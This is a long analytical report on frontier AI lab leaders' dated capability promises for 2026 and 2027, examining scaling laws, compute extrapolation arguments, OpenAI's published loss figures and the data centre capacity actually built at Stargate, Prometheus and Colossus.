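# Frontier AI lab leaders' dated promises for 2026 and 2027, and what was delivered

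## The dated promises and the terms they use

Since 2024, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have put dates on what their systems will be able to do. Some dates are for a single kind of work, such as writing software, and others are for systems that would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, possibly as soon as the end of 2026. A dated promise here is a public statement by a company or its leader that names both a capability and a time. The word "promise" is loose because some of these statements are predictions and others are targets, and the difference matters once the date arrives.

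Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. Demis Hassabis co-founded and leads Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own large models. These men see models before they are released, so what they say is informed, but they also gain when investors and governments take their dates seriously.

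### How the promises hang together

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei gave the plainest account of why one date depends on another. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked whether he stood by his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the Forum's transcript, he replied that he did not expect the date to be far off. He said Anthropic would make models that were good at coding and AI research, use them to produce the next generation sooner, and repeat the process. Some of his engineers, he said, had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote.

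*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) appeals to "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. At Davos, Amodei said that more capable models also earn more, and put Anthropic's revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Revenue can pay for more computing power. The full chain therefore runs from computing power to better models, then to code, then to research, and finally to faster AI development. The last step is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work.

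Any step in this chain can succeed while the next one fails. Amodei pointed out that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. He could easily imagine the process taking a few years, but found it hard to imagine it taking longer. Hassabis saw more obstacles. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the answer, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound and test it. He also thought that current systems could not come up with a good question or hypothesis, and that there might still be "one or two missing ingredients".

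Amodei attributed the gap between their timelines to how fast the labs "close the loop on coding". That seems to slightly misread Hassabis, who said he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics but had doubts about how far engineering and mathematics can take anyone in the natural sciences. If Hassabis is right, the early steps could arrive on time and the later ones could still slip by years.

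### What the speakers measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows so fast that people count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7). Company leaders often talk instead about the electrical power the machines draw, measured in gigawatts. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would need about five gigawatts. Power indicates the size of the machine, but compute also depends on how efficient the chips are and how long the training run lasts.

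An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as a code editor or a browser. It acts, checks the result and adjusts. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, used "closing the loop" for this behaviour when he introduced the recording from Davos. Amodei and Hassabis used the same phrase for models that help build their successors, which is a much larger claim.

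Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark covers only one kind of work, and it stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. A capability index avoids both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an index, the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. A score means little by itself, but comparing scores shows how far apart models are and how fast the best score is rising.

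A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. OpenAI (2025) used the measure to explain its plans in a livestream on 28 October 2025, in which Pachocki put the then-current models at about five hours and cited their results against the best human competitors at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The following month, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described AI as able to do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour". Both statements can be true, but neither came with a success rate, and a programming contest is a tidier test than ordinary software work, so the two figures are hard to compare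 with each other or with anyone else's.

The most ambitious term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Speakers disagree about the details. Minton Beddoes summarized Hassabis's standard as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and Hassabis added that he includes working robotics. Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" in the livestream and said that a date for an automated researcher was more useful than a definition of AGI that tries to satisfy everyone.

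Amodei dislikes the term too and writes of "powerful AI". His definition, from an essay of October 2024, is unusually full:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming.
- It can use everything a person working at a computer can use, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification where it needs to.
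- It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or as a team, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

A system could meet the first of these conditions in mathematics and programming and still fail the third. This is one reason people keep arguing about whether the promised AI has arrived without reaching agreement.

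### Forecasts and goals

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, while a goal is what a company is trying to bring about. Forecasts also differ in strength, usually shown by the verb. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it might take much longer. No later event can make that statement false. Five months later, in a post about its White House submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That forecast could prove false, and it can be checked by mid-2027. The post credits Amodei's essay for the expectation, although the essay had offered only a possibility.

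Missing a goal is different from getting a forecast wrong. "Our goal is by March of 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher," Altman said in the livestream. If March 2028 passes without one, OpenAI will have fallen short of its plan, but Altman will not have misjudged the odds, because he gave none. He said the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably", and Pachocki said the dates might be "quite wrong". The goal is still some evidence of what the people directing the work expected. OpenAI was organising its research around these dates, and Altman called both of them "plausible", which amounts to a weak forecast.

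Between October and November 2025, the forecasts from Altman and OpenAI for 2026 became more confident, but the discoveries they predicted became smaller. In June, Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can work out novel insights. In the October livestream, he thought it "plausible" that the models of 2026 would begin to make small discoveries. By November, OpenAI's wording was "we expect", and the discoveries were "very small".

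### Twelve promises and their deadlines

The promises below stand in the order in which the speakers made them. Quotation marks enclose the speakers' own words.

| Speaker | Date said | Promise | Deadline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None; 2026 is the earliest date | Forecast of a possibility |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "We expect" powerful AI | "Late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast |
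| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | Training one frontier model will take "approximately five gigawatts" | By 2027 | Forecast |
| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" (likely) | End of 2026 | Forecast |
| Altman | June 2025 | Robots that "can do tasks in the real world" (may arrive) | End of 2027 | Forecast of a possibility |
| Pachocki, for OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | "Quite capable AI research interns" | September 2026 | Goal |
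| Pachocki and Altman, for OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | "A true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Goal |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Forecast |
| Amodei, at the World Economic Forum | January 2026 | A model might do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in "six to 12 months" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Forecast of a possibility |
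| Amodei, at the World Economic Forum | January 2026 | AI might be "better than humans at everything" in one to two years, "maybe a little longer" | January 2027 to January 2028, or somewhat later | Forecast of a possibility |
| Amodei, at the World Economic Forum | January 2026, repeating a statement from 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go in "one to five years" | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | Forecast of a possibility |
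| Hassabis, at the World Economic Forum | January 2026, repeating a statement from 2025 | A 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade | Forecast with a probability |

Ten of the twelve promises are forecasts, and five of those are only about what could, might or may happen. Several deadlines are also vague. For example, Minton Beddoes, restating Hassabis's forecast for him to confirm, said "the end of the decade", which Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) gave as 2030.

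AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions about AI, lists three well-known forecasts with 2025 deadlines by heads of frontier labs. Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

This report gives each promise one of five verdicts. A promise is met if what the speaker described existed by the deadline, partly met if only some of it did, and missed if none of it did. It is open if the deadline has not yet passed. It is not gradable if the wording allows no test, and the most common reason is that the speaker said only that something "could" happen. A forecast that gives a 50% chance is also hard to grade, because neither outcome on its own proves the speaker wrong. An open promise can be met early, since a discovery made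 in May counts towards a forecast for the year, but it cannot be graded as missed until the deadline passes.

By early December 2026, only one of the twelve deadlines has fully passed, the one for the research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, states that the company reached the goal it had set itself, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

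The forecasts of insights and discoveries run until 31 December 2026. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the session where Amodei made his forecast about software engineers to 20 January, so that window opened on 20 July 2026 and closes on 20 January 2027. Anthropic's window for powerful AI has also opened, and it closes at an unstated point in early 2027. The earliest date in Amodei's range for entry-level jobs passed in mid-2026, and the latest is more than three years away. The dates for five-gigawatt training, robots, AI better than humans at everything, the automated researcher and Hassabis's even odds all fall in 2027 or later.

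## How growing computing power was turned into dates

Several of these dates rest on the same argument, known as compute extrapolation. The argument is that computing power grows at a fairly steady rate, models improve measurably as it grows, and with enough of it they will match skilled humans. Anyone who knows the growth rate and how much computing power is enough can work out a year. Published measurements support the first part of the argument, but estimates of how much computing power is needed to reach a given level of human skill are mostly judgement.

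### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens. They then measured the loss on text they had held back from training. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was a co-author. When the researchers split the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power of compute:

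L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute (2^20). The result was striking because the same relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, builds this into the formula by adding a floor:

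L(C) = L∞ + k · C^−α

L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer adds, k is a constant, and α is again a small exponent. The slope differs between experimental settings, so the formula describes the range where researchers have measured it and may not hold outside it.

Within that range, a developer can estimate a model's average prediction error before paying to train it. The formula doesn't include time, so it yields a date only if someone also assumes how fast compute will grow. It also doesn't predict which skills a model will gain, so an 11% reduction in that error might mean slightly better spelling or the ability to prove theorems.

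In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the small exponents in these curves show how poorly language models turn resources into accuracy. He compares this to an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, where computer scientists would not call it great progress if researchers kept reducing the constant factor. Ord and the lab leaders agree about the curves but disagree about whether each 11% is worth the resources it takes, which depends on what the model can do afterwards.

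### From growth rates to a calendar

If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it gains log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year. Compute is not the only thing that grows. Better methods also let developers reach the same performance with less of it, and researchers combine the two into "effective compute". Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes its definition from Epoch: the increase in scale that would match a given performance if nobody had invented anything new. The growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add:

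years needed = orders of magnitude needed ÷ (log₁₀ g_compute + log₁₀ g_algorithms)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. That is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude takes about ten months. A forecaster who starts at the end of 2026 and thinks the target needs two more orders of magnitude would predict that it will be reached around September 2028. If the target actually needs one, it would be reached around November 2027, and if it needs four, around May 2030.

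The growth rates matter too, as the next table shows. An error of one order of magnitude costs more time when growth is slow.

| Assumption | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Orders of magnitude a year | Shift in the date for an error of one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5× | 3× | 1.18 | 10 months |
| Aschenbrenner's 2024 rates | 3.2× | 3.2× | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Compute growth slows | 2× | 3× | 0.78 | 15 months |
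| No algorithmic progress | 5× | none | 0.70 | 17 months |

Fivefold annual growth is itself an ambitious assumption. Each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last. In Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch data analyst Josh You called it unrealistic to repeat that increase every two years, which would require capacity to grow tenfold each year. Repeating it every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible. Companies may not be able to pay for and build that much capacity on time, and any delay would push back every date that depends on it.

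### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known calculation of this kind came from outside the labs' leadership. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he compared the resulting gain in ability to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. On his website, Situational Awareness, he attributed about half an order of magnitude a year to compute and another half to better algorithms, and concluded that a second jump of the same size would come by 2027. He called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

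At those rates, growth over four years comes to four orders of magnitude, a little short of the 4.5 to 6 in the jump he wanted to repeat. A third ingredient, which he called "unhobbling", makes up some of the difference. It covers changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. It has no natural unit, so it is hard to add to the other two.

Some of his inputs are better supported than others. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This is an increase of 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude, so raw compute accounted for most of that first jump. His estimate of algorithmic progress rests mainly on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where efficiency improved by half an order of magnitude a year from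 2012 to 2021. The digest describes the data for language models as scarcer, though they seem to show a similar trend.

Aschenbrenner published the calculation behind his date. A reader who expects the rate of algorithmic progress to halve can enter a quarter of an order of magnitude a year instead of a half and see how much later the date becomes. The lab leaders' own versions of the calculation are harder to redo.

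### How the lab leaders make the step

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what had changed in three years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei replied that the models had moved from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, with code further ahead. He said this was roughly what he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two".

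Amodei's forecast rests on a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". He holds that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and enough numerical stability to keep training running smoothly. The published scaling laws cover pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later phase in which developers set the model tasks and reward success. Patel objected that nobody has published a scaling law for that phase. Amodei answered that Anthropic sees the same pattern there, with scores on many kinds of task rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

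That evidence is strongest for tasks where a machine can check the answer. Amodei gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his shorthand for powerful AI, would arrive within ten years. He attributed part of the remaining doubt to possible disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and part to work that is hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He was much less confident about the precise date than about the direction of progress, and had only "a hunch", at about even odds, that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

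By June the wording was firmer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer, we are likely to get" powerful AI. At the rates in the worked example, a year or two adds 1.2 to 2.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Amodei gave no amount of compute, though, and scaling laws don't include time, so his forecast assumes that companies will keep adding compute at roughly the present pace. His January essay had already said powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, so his estimate of the time remaining had not shortened in five months.

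In the same June passage, Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power" and linked to the 2020 paper he co-authored. The paper's equations show only that prediction error falls slowly as compute increases.

Altman described almost the opposite shape. In February 2025 he published *Three Observations*, the first of which is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he had in mind were mainly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. As a formula:

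I = a · log₁₀(R)

If resources R grow by a factor of g each year, intelligence I rises by a constant a · log₁₀(g) each year, so exponential growth in resources produces linear progress. Altman's argument for acceleration was economic. He claimed that the value of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential", and so saw no reason for investment to stop growing. The logarithm is a fair approximation to the 2020 law over a limited range, because each tenfold increase in resources reduces loss by a similar amount. But Altman's intelligence, unlike loss, has no unit. The formula cannot produce a date without a value for a and a level of I that counts as human.

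Altman's essay says that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. His second observation, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, would explain the date. After ten years, that AI would be ten billion times cheaper, and the world has about eight billion people. Altman did not give this derivation himself, but if it is right, his 2035 date is a forecast about price. It would hold even if the models stopped getting smarter, provided they were already about as capable as a person.

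Pachocki's argument for OpenAI's research goals began with the length of task that a model can finish. He expected that length to grow as models used more compute while working on a problem. Unlike the other two versions of the argument, this one doesn't require converting a model's loss into a skill, because task length is already measured in human terms, as is OpenAI's definition of an intern. Its weakness is that it extrapolates the trend in task length, which is the very thing that needs explaining. Growing compute is one reason to expect the trend to continue, but no equation connects the two. The Information reported the resulting dates as a "very specific prediction", although Altman had presented them as goals.

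### From orders of magnitude to a human level

The human stages are the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments. Aschenbrenner predicts the next jump from a single earlier one, from preschooler to high-schooler, whose size is uncertain. The data don't show that equal amounts of effective compute produce equal amounts of schooling, or that the stage after high school is AGI. The labels are also loose, since his high-schooler could ace college exams. Amodei admits that the frontier is "a little bit uneven", and he told Patel that models train on trillions of tokens while people never see trillions of words. There is no obvious reason to expect a system that learns so differently to pass the human milestones in the human order.

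GPT-4.5 shows how the step can fail. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 after a large pretraining effort. In the notes *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's staff describes the whole GPT series as a bet that test loss is predictable and that lower loss means greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Many users found the model disappointing. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Coding was the skill that OpenAI's plans depended on most, and the additional compute did not deliver it, though it may well have reduced test loss as predicted.

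Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the same ingredients as Aschenbrenner's count: an estimate of the compute required, projected algorithmic progress, investment, and the price and supply of hardware. With default settings drawn from historical estimates, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by the 2050s. Transformative AI is a different target from AGI, and the model gives a spread of probabilities, whereas Aschenbrenner picked a year. Even so, two versions of the same method give results decades apart, and much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much compute the goal needs.

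A Redwood Research post includes a guess that a company which fully automated its AI research could gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year, about five years' worth at the rates above. Here too, nobody can tell from the scaling law what AI could do with that much more compute.

Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably reply that it has worked. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his economics exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one within two months, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* recounts. Caplan had judged models by what they could do at the time rather than by how fast they were improving. Amodei relies on this record in his January essay. In a sentence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted, he allowed that continued exponential progress "is not certain" but pointed to a decade of evidence for it. If it continues, he wrote,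 AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within "a few years".

Amodei has also made at least one forecast of this type that a critic accepts as correct. Three years before they spoke in 2026, he told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person during an hour of conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had assumed such a system would also automate large parts of office work, and it had not.

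This record is considerable evidence against the claim that progress is about to stop, but much weaker evidence for a particular year. Amodei's own margin of error is a year or two either way, and he was forecasting powerful AI one to two years ahead. That is precise enough to distinguish the late 2020s from the 2040s, but hardly early 2027 from 2028. He also said he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code", which became his company's main business.

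### OpenAI publishes its loss figures

Until recently, outsiders had to argue about this without seeing how far the labs' best models had moved along the curve. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses from GPT-3.5 onward in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported them as log-perplexity, another name for the loss in Kaplan's equations. Perplexity is e raised to that number, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms as the 2020 paper did. A log-perplexity of 0.99 would then mean that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 would mean a choice among 2.1.

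| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | "Further transformative capabilities", which he does not name |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining.

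Loss has not fallen steadily across OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, went through the data points and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and then fell a long way. This does not refute the scaling law, which predicts lower loss only when a developer adds compute. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to an Epoch estimate that Transformer reported. OpenAI's models still improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, while their loss barely changed, because of reinforcement learning and letting models reason before they answer. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning brings a "drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity.

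He attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-running investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models. The best public loss data from a frontier lab therefore show loss stalling for nearly three years and then falling quickly. A straight-line forecast based on these data in 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026.

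Pachocki is more candid about the step from loss to skill than most people who have put dates on it. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these loss values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI labs, said more bluntly in a reaction Mowshowitz collected that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Mowshowitz doubts that the fall in loss to 0.76 caused the leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

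These figures can be used to estimate roughly when a model will reach a given loss. If the 2020 exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would take about seven times the effective compute, or (0.76 / 0.69)^20. At fifteenfold growth a year, that is about eight or nine months. With an exponent of 0.03, it would take 25 times the compute and 14 months. OpenAI could replace these guesses with its real exponent and forecast reasonably well when the loss will reach 0.69, but Pachocki says he does not know what a model at that level will be able to do.

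The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not correct for that. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

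Nobody knows the floor of the curve (L∞ in the formula above) either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, perplexity will fall more slowly, but each small drop will bring a larger gain in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes perplexity hard to use as a test, because both a fast fall and a slow one would count as progress.

Pachocki wanted the numbers mainly for safety. He proposed that companies agree on a perplexity value that none of them would go beyond until they can monitor their models better, but he didn't suggest a first limit or a date for setting one. The only year he attached to a capability is 2027, when he said AI "could conceivably" produce an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining. He based that year on watching OpenAI's models suddenly solve one open mathematics problem after another, not on the loss curve, and he acknowledged that deep learning research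 depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

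## Data centres and training budgets promised for 2026 and 2027

Extrapolating from compute gives a date only if companies keep adding computing power, and the lab leaders made dated promises about that too. These promises should be easier to check because data centres are large buildings, but companies use "capacity" loosely. Announced capacity may exist only in a press release, while contracted capacity has a supplier who has agreed to deliver it. Built capacity has finished halls and cooling equipment. Only running capacity, which has working chips and a power supply, can train a model.

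A data centre programme's planned capacity can be far larger than the capacity it has running. In September 2025, Stargate, the joint data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had seven gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, one building was running, with a capacity of about 0.1 gigawatts.

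### How outsiders measure a data centre

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch counts cooling units and fans on satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts that to megawatts. When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. It also uses permits, company filings and drone video. Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 700 megawatts probably has between 500 and 980.

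Epoch AI's main figure is IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40%, so a company that claims a gigawatt for a whole site might have only 710 to 830 megawatts of IT power. Epoch also notes that some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power, and others once the chips are online.

### OpenAI's million chips and the first Stargate site

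On 20 July 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of the year. GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing. xAI was running about 200,000 of them at the time, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By the end of 2025, the four largest sites it listed OpenAI as using had about 980,000 H100-equivalents in total, more than half of which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The number of physical chips was lower, because each of the newer chips at Abilene counts as about 2.5 H100s. But Epoch's database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI may have rented more elsewhere. Altman's promise can't be graded because he didn't say whether shared or older chips counted.

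The Stargate data centre in Abilene was half complete when OpenAI and Oracle showed journalists around on 23 September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its IT power at 206 megawatts at the end of that year and 412 in late May 2026. On 10 September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch estimates, based on the pace of construction, that the site has been complete since 1 November, at 824 megawatts.

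Even careful outside analysts can mistake built capacity for running capacity. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts of total power, with four buildings operating. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were operating, and Epoch halved its figure, according to its *Changelog*.

The partners had also hoped to commit ten gigawatts by the end of 2025. By April 2026 the seven US sites had just over nine gigawatts of planned capacity, but only Abilene was running. Epoch expected five of the other six to be finished in late 2028 and had no completion date for the sixth. OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Abilene's first two buildings were built in 12 months, faster than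 any others Cleanview had measured, but that Stargate as a whole has since fallen behind competitors.

The chips for OpenAI's research intern arrived on time. Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to run its automated research systems on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). By September 2026, Oracle had delivered six buildings at Abilene, each holding about 50,000 GPUs, for a total of roughly 300,000. That total doesn't show how many were used for research rather than for serving ChatGPT users.

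### Gigawatt clusters at Meta and xAI

In July 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would launch a one-gigawatt "supercluster" called Prometheus in 2026. Economy Middle East reported that it would be in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the site had 471 megawatts of IT power on 31 August 2026. Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents to save time, and an infrared drone video from that day showed heat from four of the six tents beside the southern power plant. Another 12 tents to the north looked finished but had no power.

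Epoch projected that Prometheus would have 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November, based mostly on when the gas plants are due to open, and expects no further increase until mid-January. Including overheads, the total would be between 810 and 950 megawatts, so Prometheus will probably end the year a little short of a gigawatt even on this measure, which favours Meta. IT power alone would not reach a gigawatt until mid-2028. Meta may count more buildings than Epoch, which removed five data centres and a tent from its tally in April because it concluded they were not part of the AI cluster.

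The tents at Prometheus still needed electricity, but money does not seem to have been the obstacle. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, while Epoch puts the cost of the finished Prometheus at about $39 billion.

In January 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, was the first gigawatt training cluster in operation and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch's satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

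Later evidence against Musk's claims came from his own company. xAI merged with SpaceX in February, and SpaceX's filing for its share offering put the first cluster at Colossus 2 at about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses that filing and now puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. With overheads, the whole site probably passed one gigawatt between April and June. By late November, Epoch AI put its IT power at 1,246 megawatts, making it the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of. Both of Musk's dates were wrong, but the site grew fivefold in under a year, which is remarkably fast.

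SpaceX's figures are closer to Epoch's satellite estimates than Musk's posts are to either. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 add up to about 1.3 gigawatts.

Much of this capacity doesn't train Musk's models. Anthropic has used all of Colossus 1 since May, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and also uses part of Colossus 2. Musk keeps raising his targets. On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call he said capacity at the end of 2027 would be closer to ten gigawatts than five, and by the next call his figure was 13 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*.

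### Amodei's ladder of training costs

On a 2024 podcast, Amodei said that current models cost about $100 million to train and that some in training cost "more like a billion". He also discussed models costing "ten or a hundred billion" and said, "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. That November, he expected training runs to cost a few billion dollars each in 2025 and possibly more than $10 billion for a single model in 2026, according to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute. He also expected that by 2027 companies would aim to build $100 billion training clusters.

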